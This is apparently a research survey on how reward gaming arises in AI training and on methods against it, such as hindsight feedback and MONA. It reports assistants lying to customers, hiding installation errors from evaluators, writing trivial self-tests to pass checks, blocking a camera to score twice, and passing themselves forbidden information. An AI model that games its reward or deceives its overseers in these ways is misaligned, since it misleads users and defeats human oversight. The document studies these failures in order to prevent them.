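In one task, people judged inequalities by rough estimation, without looking anything up. For example, they had to say whether the weight in pounds of \$600 in quarters, multiplied by the area of Canada in square miles, is below 328 million. A quick guess is little better than chance, but with a few minutes someone can work out that 2,400 quarters weigh about 30 pounds and that Canada covers nearly 4 million square miles, so the product is below 120 million. People gave a probability after 15 seconds, could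 revise it during the next 60, and then had another 180 for a final answer, so a slow judgement could take 17 times as long as a quick one.

In the other task, people judged whether statements by politicians and journalists were true, and could search the web. The three periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The verdicts of Politifact's professional fact-checkers served as the correct answers.

Evans and colleagues then hid most of the slow judgements and tried to predict held-out ones. They measured error as the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the one the person gave. The table shows the results for one of their best methods, which pooled everyone's answers to the same question and modelled how those answers changed over time.

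| Slow judgements kept for training | Error on estimation | Error on political statements |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| About 10% | 0.107 | 0.126 |
| About 3% | 0.114 | 0.127 |
| None (always predict 50%) | 0.138 | 0.137 |

In the estimation task, the method kept about 60% of its small advantage over always predicting 50% when it had only 3% of the slow judgements. With all the data, its typical prediction missed by about 31 percentage points, against 37 for always predicting 50%. For political statements, the figures were 35 and 37.

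Evans and colleagues call their dataset seriously limited, for three reasons. Slow judgements were more accurate than quick ones, but by less than they had hoped, so a model could learn little about the effect of thinking. They could not distinguish real differences between people from noise, partly because many people answered only a few questions. They also had fewer than 2,500 questions per task, too few for their models to learn to predict a question's difficulty from its wording.

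The last problem matters most for training an AI system, because a reward model has to score outputs that nobody has judged. The method in the table could not do this because it ignored the wording and relied on other people's answers to the same question. Today's language models would probably use the wording better. Evans and colleagues recommend tasks that need more research and in which each extra bit of work slightly improves the answer. They worked with Ought, a research organisation, whose *Predicting Slow Judgments* lists the app that collected the data as discontinued.

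Even an accurate predictor can be overoptimized. If it has learned to rely on quick judgements, training rewards the policy for writing more replies that look right at first but wrong on reflection. To notice the change, the developer would have to keep collecting slow judgements of the policy's latest outputs.

### Help in place of time

Before the evaluator judges an output, another AI model can write a critique that points out possible flaws. In the formula above, a critique could lower $T$ by directing her to the right line, or raise $a$ by supplying a fact she didn't have. Wen and colleagues list critiques, test generation and debate among the proposed forms of help, but note that most studies of such methods had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors. They name Saunders and colleagues' work on critiques as an exception.

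Evaluators seem to benefit more from being shown evidence than from being given arguments. In their main experiment, Parrish and colleagues gave people 90 seconds with a passage. Some also got short extracts chosen to support each of the two answers, and others got the extracts together with written arguments for both sides. The extracts improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not clearly improve it further. The people who wrote the arguments did not see the opposing ones, so a critique that answers a specific claim might help more.

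*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant that cites its evidence. Reviewers used it to check court cases in which a creditor asks to win because the defendant never responded. It improved their accuracy by 6.0% and cut the time they spent on each requirement by more than 25%. However, the court filings weren't produced by an AI trained to get past the reviewers.

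The benefit of encouraging evaluators to think more depends on whether the AI assistant is right. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) studied people who used AI help to choose the legal provision that online content broke. Wrong advice made them much less accurate, especially when it was nearly right. The researchers compared conventional advice, which explains a recommendation, with an "evaluative" form meant to help people weigh the options themselves, and found that the evaluative form reduced the damage from wrong advice. When the AI was right, people scored 82.0% with the evaluative form and 86.7% with the conventional one, a difference that could be due to chance. The evaluative form did not reduce excessive removal of content when the AI's advice was too broad.

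People are not very good at checking the critique itself either. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos, and some of the assessments contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 critiques were wrong, experts would catch 44 of them, miss 56, and wrongly object to 90 correct ones.

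The experts also changed their ratings almost as rarely when the AI was wrong (21% of the time) as when it was right (17%). An evaluator's doubts about a reply can affect training only if she lowers her rating.

These studies measured help with fixed material, but a policy in training would adapt to the helper as well as to the evaluator, and would gain from mistakes that both miss. For example, an automatic check that every quotation appears word for word in the source would catch the invented evidence in Wen's experiment, but not the selective quotations. A critique also can't reveal what happens after the judgement, such as whether the laptop's hinge will break in March.

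## What changes when evaluators judge after seeing the outcome?

The customer can't know in January whether her laptop's hinge will break in March. By April she knows, so a rating she gives then doesn't depend on a forecast the assistant could have influenced.

### The forecast inside an immediate rating

When the customer rates the chat, she has to predict how useful the laptop will be. Liang and colleagues call the benefit she expects the foresight value. They contrast it with a hindsight value, which uses beliefs about the laptop that the conversation can't change:

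$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b^H(\cdot \mid z^H)}\big[EU(s, z^H)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W(\cdot \mid z^W)}\big[EU(s, z^H)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the true state of the world after the chat, including whether the laptop has the port, and $z^H$ is the customer's state of mind. $EU(s, z^H)$ is her expected total benefit if the world is in state $s$ and she acts on what she now believes, for example by buying. The formulas differ only in where the beliefs about $s$ come from. The first uses the customer's own belief $b^H$. The second uses $P^W$, the belief of a world model (an AI model that predicts what will happen) based on its own information $z^W$.

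Suppose the purchase is worth 1 to her if the laptop has the port and −1 if it doesn't, and buying nothing is worth 0. The assistant's lie makes her 95% sure of the port, so the lie's foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. If the world model uses the specification sheet but gets the port wrong one time in ten, the lie's hindsight value is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. An honest "no" that loses the sale is worth 0 under either formula. Immediate feedback therefore rewards the lie, while hindsight feedback penalises it even though the world model makes mistakes.

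This works only if the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant told the user. If the world model had access to the chat and treated the false claim as true 60% of the time, the lie would be worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and would beat honesty again. For a language model, Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt.

The assistant could still try to change what the customer wants. If it persuaded her that nobody needs HDMI any more, she might be content with the laptop after a week. The theory doesn't cover this, because it treats her preferences as fixed. The evaluator sees the conversation as well as the outcome, so a charming reply can still earn a better rating than a curt one.

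### Training on simulated outcomes

In a 2024 workshop version of the paper, Liang and colleagues credited the hindsight gained "by simply delaying human feedback". But real outcomes take time to arrive, and letting people make bad purchases to collect training data is hard to justify. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), uses simulated outcomes instead:

1. A real or simulated user talks to the assistant.
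2. The user acts on the advice, for example by buying one of three products or none.
3. The world model simulates what follows, such as whether the product meets the user's needs.
4. An evaluator sees the outcome as well as the conversation and gives feedback.
5. The developer trains the policy on that feedback.

Liang and colleagues tested the method on shopping advice, restaurant recommendations and online course advice. The assistant could see the prices of three options and a table of eight features for each, some marked "not specified", while the user had to ask about the features. For each setting, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training and kept 1,200 scenarios for testing.

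Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B as assistants. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the user, simulated the outcomes and judged which of two assistants had given better service. The researchers trained some assistants with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which uses a reward model, and others with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns directly from the comparisons.

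They also varied how much of the outcome the evaluator saw. Under partial hindsight she received limited information, such as whether the product she bought met her requirement. Under full or "oracle" hindsight she also learned the rest, including facts about the products she had not bought. These are the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

| Training method | Feedback | Average rating | True utility |
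|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight, with the assistant's own model as world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Assistants trained on immediate feedback got almost perfect ratings but left customers worse off than if they had bought nothing. PPO harmed customers more than DPO did, perhaps because it kept producing new replies and learning from their scores. Partial hindsight made the average utility positive, and full hindsight aligned ratings with utility. In the restaurant and course settings, immediate feedback also raised ratings and lowered utility, while hindsight feedback raised utility.

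Using the small assistant model as the world model reduced utility only from 0.18 to 0.12, even though that model predicted outcomes less accurately. For this task, keeping the simulation separate from the assistant's claims seems to have mattered more than making it very accurate.

Partial hindsight left one kind of gaming in place. In one test, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, but A cost \$950 and B cost \$770. The hindsight-trained assistant told her that A was the only suitable option. She bought A and paid \$180 more than she needed to, which lowered her utility from 1 to 770/950, or about 0.81. Because she got the racks she needed, an evaluator with partial hindsight could not have seen the mistake from the outcome, while one with full hindsight would have known about option B.

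The main outcome in the shopping task was whether a product had a listed feature, so a paid rater with the shop's records could have caught the same lies without any simulation. Liang and colleagues did not test this. Their results are good evidence that feedback should not depend on the assistant's claims, but weaker evidence that a model can usefully simulate events nobody has recorded yet, such as a hinge breaking.

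They also calculate how much a simulation can miss by stopping too early. If it runs for $N$ steps, the comparison of two policies can be wrong by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where each step is worth between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and $\gamma$ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. Suppose each month with the laptop is worth between 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, so that a lifetime of perfect months is worth 10. A three-month simulation could then be wrong by up to 6.6 points and a two-year simulation by up to 0.7. The limit covers only benefits after the simulation ends, not errors in the simulation itself. A longer horizon also creates more room for forms of gaming that take several steps.

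### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate feedback and the other on partial hindsight, with 200 people recruited online. Each person used one version in one of ten shopping scenarios. They could ask about the required feature and the price, and received replies the model had written in advance. They rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers chose whether to return the product.

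| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A shop that compared the assistants by their immediate ratings would have found almost no difference. OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o update had the same weakness. Training on hindsight also seems to have made immediate ratings more informative, since they correlated with true utility for the hindsight-trained assistant but had no detectable correlation with it for the other assistant.

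The study had 200 participants but fewer independent observations, because groups of ten people judged the same assistant in the same scenario. If results within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the 100 people who used each assistant are equivalent to about 18 independent ones. Even then, the gap in utility would be more than twice its standard error, and the hindsight-trained assistant did better consistently across the scenarios, so the benefit is probably real for this task. But the participants judged finished assistants, and all the training feedback came from the simulated judge, so the study doesn't show what would happen if real people supplied the hindsight feedback.

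Liang and colleagues also checked whether the effects of training on shopping conversations carried over to other tasks. They ran Llama-3-8B through standard tests before and after training:

| Test | Before training | Immediate feedback | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising made-up answers (HaluEval) | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Avoiding made-up content, average of four tasks (TrustLLM) | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
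| Changing answers to suit the user's preferences (lower is better) | 0.685 | 0.700 | 0.667 |
| Refusing to reveal private email addresses | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

The hindsight-trained model did best on every row. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, it also beat the model trained on immediate feedback. But several differences are small. Hindsight training added only 0.01 to the untrained model's score on the first test. Standard tests can also miss gaming altogether, as they did for the models that Williams and colleagues trained to manipulate a few users.

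*Machine Bullshit* (2025) studies the same problem under the name "bullshit", a term it takes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for statements made without regard for their truth. The researchers found that RLHF made such statements considerably more common in language models. They drew partly on the same shopping data, so their result isn't fully independent confirmation.

### Outcomes that the evaluator sees only in part

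Seeing the outcome helps only if it reveals what the evaluator needs to know. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses evaluators who see only part of what has already happened and have to guess the rest.

In the main example, an assistant installs drivers for a graphics card and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running calculations on the card. The evaluator reads only a log. The drivers are worth 1 point, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The assistant can suppress error messages, and a failed attempt then leaves the same log as no attempt. If the evaluator knew that the assistant had hidden a failure, she would deduct another $r$ points.

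Suppose that, when the log ends after the drivers, she puts the chance of a hidden failure at $p_H$. That possibility lowers her estimate by $p_H(5+r)$ points, whereas a visible failure lowers it by 5. Hiding errors therefore pays when

$$p_H < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

At $r = 1$, an evaluator has to be more than 83% sure that the assistant hid a failure before hiding stops paying. If she is only 50% sure, and CUDA installs successfully half the time, the options compare as follows:

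| What the assistant does | True value | Value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA with errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA with errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 |

Training selects the last option, which the evaluator overestimates by 1.5 points. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the policy earns more reward by making its results look better than they are.

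Greater suspicion can cause the opposite problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, and the evaluator is 90% sure that a short log conceals a failure. Stopping after installing the drivers is worth 1, and trying CUDA is worth −2.5. But the evaluator values stopping at −4.4, so the policy learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail and leave the errors visible in the log. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, meaning that the policy gives up real value so that the evaluator underestimates it less.

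At least one of these problems provably occurs whenever training on such feedback replaces a truly best policy with a worse one that looks better, provided the same events always produce the same log. A policy's apparent value minus its true value equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. Moving from the best policy to the best-looking one increases this difference, so the average overestimate must grow, the average underestimate must shrink, or both.

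Asking the evaluator again a week later would not help if she has learned only that CUDA is missing, because CUDA would be missing whether the installation failed or was never attempted. She needs evidence that is more likely in one case than the other, such as crashes caused by a half-finished installation.

Suppose crashes follow 80% of failed installations and 10% of cases where the assistant stopped without installing. If the evaluator initially puts the chance of a failed installation at 50% and updates correctly on whether there was a crash, her suspicion after a hidden failure averages about 75%. That is below the 83% threshold, so the assistant still benefits from hiding errors. If the crash rates are 95% and 5%, her suspicion averages about 90% and the assistant no longer benefits. Seeing the outcome removes the incentive to hide errors only if it distinguishes the two cases well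 enough.

The developer could instead try to correct for what the evaluator can't see. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes works if the developer knows exactly what the evaluator believes on seeing each log. In a second example, about installing the Python package NumPy, the developer can then work out the evaluator's real preferences from her choices. This isn't possible in the CUDA example, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages. The developer can infer only an average value for the two cases, so a reward that assigns a much higher value to switching off the messages could fit the evaluator's choices just as well as her true preferences do.

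In four small simulated tests, a correction of this kind produced the best policy three times, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. They also prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the recovered preferences, if the choices contain enough information. In practice, a developer would rarely know even roughly what an evaluator believes.

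Hindsight is no better than immediate feedback when the assistant itself reports the outcome. Lang and colleagues describe an AI that manages someone's savings and falsely assures her that they are growing, a case their theory does not cover. She could wait a year before rating the AI and still be wrong, unless she checks with the bank.

### Judging decisions by luck

Knowing the outcome can mislead even an evaluator who sees everything, because good decisions sometimes turn out badly. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although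 the physician had known the same facts in both versions.

Across all the matched cases, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70 points on average. Baron and Hershey call this outcome bias. In a related experiment, people who were asked said that outcomes should not affect their ratings, but the outcomes still did.

The effect has held up with a much larger sample. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues ran a preregistered replication with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version of a case. FORRT's atlas of replications lists theirs as successful in its entry *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*. Lewis and Simmons (2019) describe the tendency as pervasive and cite evidence of it in judgements about ethics.

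Hindsight bias is a separate error, which Fischhoff demonstrated in 1975. According to Baron and Hershey, he told people what had happened and asked what probability they would have given it beforehand. These people gave higher probabilities than people who did not know the outcome. An evaluator with this bias may blame the assistant for failing to warn about a fault that nobody could have foreseen.

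Both biases are serious when someone judges a surgeon on one operation. They matter less in training, because luck tends to average out over many examples. Suppose the assistant can recommend a laptop whose hinge breaks 10% of the time or a similar one whose hinge breaks 20% of the time. If the evaluator sees one simulated outcome for each, and only one of the two hinges breaks, she favours the better laptop 69% of the time. With 50 simulated outcomes for each, the laptop with fewer broken hinges is the better one about 94% of the time.

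However, averaging has to happen before the evaluator compares. A cheap charger might save \$20 but destroy a \$1,000 laptop 8% of the time, for an average net loss of \$60. If she compares single outcomes, she prefers the cheap charger 92% of the time, and a reward model based on the Bradley-Terry formula scores it ln(92/8), or about 2.4 points, above the safe one. If she saw 100 outcomes at once, including eight ruined laptops, she would probably choose the safe charger.

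RLHS also learns from comparisons, but in the shopping task a product either had the feature or didn't, so rare disasters did not arise.

Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that pushes every judgement the same way. If a purchase has a 60% chance of being worth 1 and a 40% chance of being worth −1, it is worth 0.2 on average. If angry customers score every failure as −2, the average reward is −0.2, and the assistant learns to talk people out of a worthwhile purchase. Evaluators' reactions to bad luck can also affect what the policy reveals. Lang and colleagues give mathematical examples in which a policy learns to hide bad luck, or to accept a loss in order to reveal good luck.

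The developer could avoid outcome bias by not telling the evaluator what happened, but the evaluator would then have to rely on what the assistant told her. Baron and Hershey accept that judging by outcomes is reasonable when the decision-maker knows much more than the judge, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to deceive. The shop's assistant fits that description, so it may be worth sometimes blaming it unfairly for bad luck in order to make lying less rewarding.

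### Simulated users and later turns

Several research groups now compute rewards from the simulated remainder of a conversation instead of from what happens after it. *CollabLLM* (2025) scores a reply by the average quality of the conversations it might lead to:

$$\text{reward} = \mathbb{E}_{t^f \sim P(t^f \mid t_{1:j})}\big[R^*(t \mid g)\big]$$

Here $t_{1:j}$ is the conversation up to and including the reply, $t^f$ is a simulated continuation, and $R^*$ measures how well the whole conversation $t$ serves the user's goal $g$. For example, if the assistant guesses what the user meant and the simulated user spends the next three turns correcting it, the reply can score lower than a clarifying question would.

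This reward takes later turns of the chat into account, but it doesn't meet the condition behind hindsight simulation because the simulated continuation depends on everything said so far, including the assistant's false claims. A simulated customer who believes the claim about the port may thank the assistant and leave. The method can catch problems that come up later in the chat, but it could easily miss one that comes up only when the customer tries to connect to the projector.

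Two papers from 2026 make the simulated users more realistic. *DiscoverLLM* gives them internal mental states, to train assistants for open-ended problems in which people's goals are still unclear. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* trains simulators to rate each of the assistant's turns from the user's point of view. But a simulator that accurately copies users' immediate reactions will also copy their mistaken forecasts.

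In *HINT-SD* (2026), after an AI agent fails at a long task, another model reviews the whole attempt, picks out a step that contributed to the failure and writes feedback on it. Training on only the first such step was enough to bring substantial gains over the baselines. The reviewing model's feedback also worked better than raw output from the agent's environment, such as an error message. Reviewing is easier when the failure is visible, as it is here, than when the agent has concealed it.

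Any method that simulates users or outcomes needs the simulation to resemble real people. Liang and colleagues compared their simulated judge with 30 people in each of ten scenarios. The judge preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. This evidence is encouraging but limited, since a judge that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still match all ten about once in 20 tries. The people also seem to have chosen between the shops without seeing how their purchases turned out, so the comparison gives little evidence about whether simulated hindsight resembles real hindsight.

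Predicting individuals is harder than predicting a majority. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a language model saw some of a buyer's choices between product descriptions and predicted the rest. It was right 61.6% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and the researchers judged this too low to replace human evaluation. *TellOnce* (2026) tested a simulated user of a coding assistant against 790 moments from the work of five AI researchers. When one of them had corrected the assistant, the simulated user identified the preference behind the correction 66.8% of the time.

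A developer can use real conversations to improve a simulated user. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) has several models act out a conversation from a written description of the user, compares the results with what the user did, and revises the description to cover what was missing. This should help a simulated customer behave more like the real one during the chat. To predict whether she will still be happy with the laptop in April, the developer would also need records of what happened to customers after their chats.

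## Can rewarding later outcomes teach longer-running forms of gaming?

If the shop judges the assistant in April, everything the assistant does before April can affect what the evaluator sees. Suppose the shop wants to score each sale by whether the laptop met the customer's needs. Few customers answer surveys, so the shop compares the laptop with the note the assistant wrote about those needs at the start of the chat. For the customer who gives presentations, the assistant could write "needs an HDMI port", or it could write "needs a laptop for work", which almost any laptop would match.

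*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025) divides reward gaming into two kinds. In single-step gaming, one undesired action earns a high reward, such as a false claim about the port that earns five stars. Multi-step gaming takes at least two steps, which earn the high reward together but not separately. For example, writing a vague note gains the assistant nothing by itself, and selling an unsuitable laptop would fail against a precise note, but doing both earns full marks. A step ends when the policy receives a reward or a response it can react to, so one message to the customer is usually one step.

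### How a later reward pays for an earlier step

Suppose a reviewer reads each note the same day and gives a reward of 0.2 for a precise note and 0.1 for a vague one. In April the shop gives a reward of 1 if the laptop matches the note and 0 if it doesn't. The assistant finds a matching laptop for 70% of precise notes and all vague ones.

| Note | Reviewer's score | Average score in April | Total |
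|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Vague | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that come after it. For the action at step $i$, it looks for the policy that achieves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{j=i}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\Big]$$

where $s_j$ is the situation at step $j$, $a_j$ is the action, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the one before. With $\gamma = 1$, the vague note wins by 0.2.

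Training can produce this scheme without anyone planning it, as long as the assistant occasionally writes a vague note by chance. Chats with a vague note score higher on average, so training makes everything the assistant did in them more likely, including the note. As vague notes become common, recommending an unsuitable laptop lowers the score less, so the assistant has less incentive to find a suitable one.

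Giving later rewards less weight helps only if the developer reduces that weight, $\gamma$, to one third or less. Above one third, the vague note still earns more total weighted reward, because $0.1 + \gamma > 0.2 + 0.7\gamma$.

Having someone score each step is not enough either. The reviewer preferred the precise note, but the April reward outweighed that preference. Farquhar and colleagues make the same point about process supervision, in which evaluators score the steps of a task as well as its result. If training still maximises the sum of the scores, it favours a process that looks good and earns a high final reward, whether or not the result is good.

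Longer tasks give a policy more chances to interfere with the checks on its work and can take it into situations that evaluators have never seen. In an interview by Filan (2025), David Lindner, one of the paper's authors, suggested that people in such situations may trust the numerical reward more than their own understanding.

### Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval

Farquhar and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, propose to stop later rewards from counting towards earlier actions. Myopic optimisation trains each action only on its own reward:

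$$\max_{a_i}\; r(s_i, a_i)$$

In the shop example, a precise note would then get a reward of 0.2 and a vague one 0.1, so training would favour the precise note. The April score would still train the recommendation, because that score is the reward for that step.

But many useful steps earn no reward of their own. If nobody reviewed the notes, myopic training would give the assistant no reason to write good ones. The proposed method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), therefore adds an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task:

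$$\max_{a_i}\; \big[\, r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i) \,\big]$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the foresight approval. The overseer can spend weeks on the estimate, commission research or ask the policy to explain itself, but she must not look at what the action led to. To train a neural network this way, the developer splits each recorded attempt into one-step episodes, adds the approval to each step's reward, and otherwise uses a standard training algorithm.

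Roughly, a policy has a control incentive on something if it could raise its score by controlling that thing directly. Farquhar and colleagues prove that under MONA, the action at step $i$ carries this incentive only for the situation it immediately produces and for its own two rewards, while under ordinary reinforcement learning the incentive also covers every later situation and reward.

The proof draws the task as a diagram of causes. Write $x_i$ for the situation right after action $a_i$. That situation affects the next one, and so on, until some later situation $x_j$ determines a reward $r_j$:

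$$a_i \rightarrow x_i \rightarrow x_{i+1} \rightarrow \dots \rightarrow x_j \rightarrow r_j$$

Under a known criterion, an action has a control incentive for something exactly when that thing lies on a path of arrows from the action to a reward that counts towards the action's score. Ordinary reinforcement learning counts every later reward, so every later situation lies on such a path. MONA counts only $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$, and the paths to them pass through $x_i$ but no later situation. The note still affects the April score, but training no longer uses that score to reinforce or discourage the note.

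Under the theorem, the policy still has an incentive to impress the overseer, because her approval is one of the two rewards that count. The theorem also covers only the incentives that training creates, so a model that acquired goals in some other way might still carry out a long scheme. Finally, the proof assumes that no arrow leads from later events to the approval. If the overseer checks the April results before she scores the note, she adds that arrow and the theorem no longer applies.

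### A model that writes its own tests

In the main experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, each with an input and the output a correct program should give, and then wrote the program. A fixed copy of Gemini scored the tests for validity and correctness, but wasn't told to check how much of the problem they covered. The program's score was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 for every character of code. The test score counted for a tenth as much as the program score. The task represents work that a developer can't check independently, so the AI system has to help define success.

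Farquhar and colleagues trained on 649 problems, kept 500 for evaluation, and ran each method with ten random seeds. Gemini could already solve such problems, so to leave room for improvement they told it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. Both methods used the same step-by-step scores and differed only in whether the program's score also counted towards the reward for the tests.

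After 300 to 400 training steps, both models wrote better programs, but the one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was already writing narrower tests. One problem asked for a program that capitalises the first and last letter of each word. That model's tests all used a single word or an empty string, while the MONA model also tested whole sentences.

The gaming was clear by about 500 training steps. Given a problem about sorting a list, the ordinary model wrote the same test ten times, with the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as both input and expected output, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA model's program called Python's sorting function. The trick gained the ordinary model only 0.016 points on this problem, the penalty for the eight extra characters needed to call the function. It gains more on problems where a correct program is long or hard to get right. Later in training,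 the ordinary model settled on repeating one test and returning a constant.

The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning ended with the higher training reward, but the MONA model did better on separate tests of good quality. Both models tried trivial tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced them.

It is less obvious why MONA produced *good* tests. Filan objected that ten copies of one correct test should score as well for correctness as ten varied tests, so a myopic policy would gain no reward by avoiding them. Lindner replied that it would gain no reward by adopting them either, and would probably keep its initial behaviour. He also thought that the scoring model had favoured comprehensive tests without being told to. The team did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. MONA removed the reward for making the tests trivial, but the model's initial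 behaviour and the scoring model's preference for comprehensive tests probably contributed to their quality. If the shop's reviewer gave every note 0.2, MONA would not make the assistant's notes more precise.

In a second task, involving loan applications, ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to pass itself information it was not supposed to use, but MONA did not.

### A camera and two boxes

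The third task, Camera Dropbox, is a grid world that allows much longer plans. An agent on a four-by-four grid can push two boxes towards a hole in one corner. It earns 1 point for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 for each move, and an attempt lasts at most 50 moves. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the attempt when it detects a box dropping in. But the agent can first block the camera with a box and then put both boxes in the hole. An intended route of 6 moves would earn 0.94 points, while a 16-move route that blocks the camera would earn 1.84.

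To calculate approval, Farquhar and colleagues computed a policy that puts in only one box, and scored each action by that policy's expected performance from there. Blocking the camera doesn't help a policy that stops at one box, so the action earns no extra approval. The overseer therefore only has to see no benefit in blocking the camera, and doesn't have to recognise it as cheating.

They then varied the optimisation horizon, which is the number of steps over which later rewards count towards an action. At a horizon of one step, which is MONA, the agent put in one box. As the horizon grew, it blocked the camera from more and more starting positions. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but some horizons were long enough for the task and too short for the agent to learn to block the camera. Lindner recalled that horizons of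 about 5 to 15 steps worked with noisy approval. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to manage the task, yet it gamed less than with very noisy approval.

The safe range also grew when the agent needed more boxes to block the camera, because it then took longer to benefit from the scheme. A developer working outside grid worlds wouldn't know how many steps the shortest scheme takes, and would have to use a low estimate.

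Random errors are a mild test of the effects of bad approval. Filan pointed out that people's mistakes follow patterns, and Lindner agreed that a systematic bias could do more damage, especially if it favoured the first step of a scheme. The experiment does not measure the effect of this kind of shared error.

Farquhar and colleagues also ran the task with a neural network. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, extracted the final rates from the data they released:

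| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the camera and scores twice | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Puts in one box, as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% |
| Fails | 0.7% | 0.1% |

Heath took these numbers from the original result files without retraining the networks, so the numbers confirm the first experiment's findings but don't replicate them. In another run, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA from a network that always blocked the camera, and the network learned to stop. So MONA can remove this behaviour as well as keep a policy from discovering it.

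### Approval that depends on outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues also tried producing approval automatically. In the loan task, a frozen model, which training never changed, finished the job after the policy's first step, and the reward it earned became the approval for that step. The policy could not learn to coordinate its first step with later ones, because the frozen model took those later steps. Instead, the policy learned to slant the tone of its text in a way that swayed the frozen model, and the gaming returned.

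The shop would have the same problem if its reviewer scored each note by how often laptops matched notes of that kind, because vague notes would get 1.0 and precise ones 0.7. Cutting the credit between steps doesn't help if the approval scores are themselves based on later results.

Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to produce approval, which they expect to become less safe as outcomes play a larger part:

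| How the overseer scores a step | What could get through |
|---|---|
| Asks whether it would help her finish the task herself | Very little, though she also rejects good steps that she couldn't follow up |
| Predicts how useful it will be if the AI carries on | Steps that seem useful to her and aren't |
| Relies on a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | Schemes that the forecaster foresees but doesn't mention |
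| Finishes the task herself, perhaps in a simulator, and uses the score | Schemes that she completes without noticing |
| Lets the AI finish in a simulator and looks at the result | Schemes that work in the simulator |
| Lets the AI finish in reality and uses the final reward | Everything that ordinary reinforcement learning allows |

They think the second method will often be the right one and used it in their main language-model experiments. Nobody has yet measured the whole range in a realistic task.

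The prediction market example shows that a better forecast can make approval worse. An overseer has no reason to approve of the vague note if she foresees neither its effect on the April score nor the trick behind it, and she will reject it if she foresees both. But she may approve of it if she correctly predicts a high score without foreseeing how the assistant will get it. Filan gave the example of an AI that sets up a company or a program to pursue a target. An overseer may be confident that it will hit the target without knowing how. Lindner thought this would seldom happen to a person imagining the future, but agreed that it could happen with a prediction market.

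Heath's own experiments replaced the perfect overseer in Camera Dropbox with a learned one. Two simple classifiers, trained on recorded attempts, estimated the chance of the intended behaviour and the chance of camera blocking, and the approval was the first estimate minus the second. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

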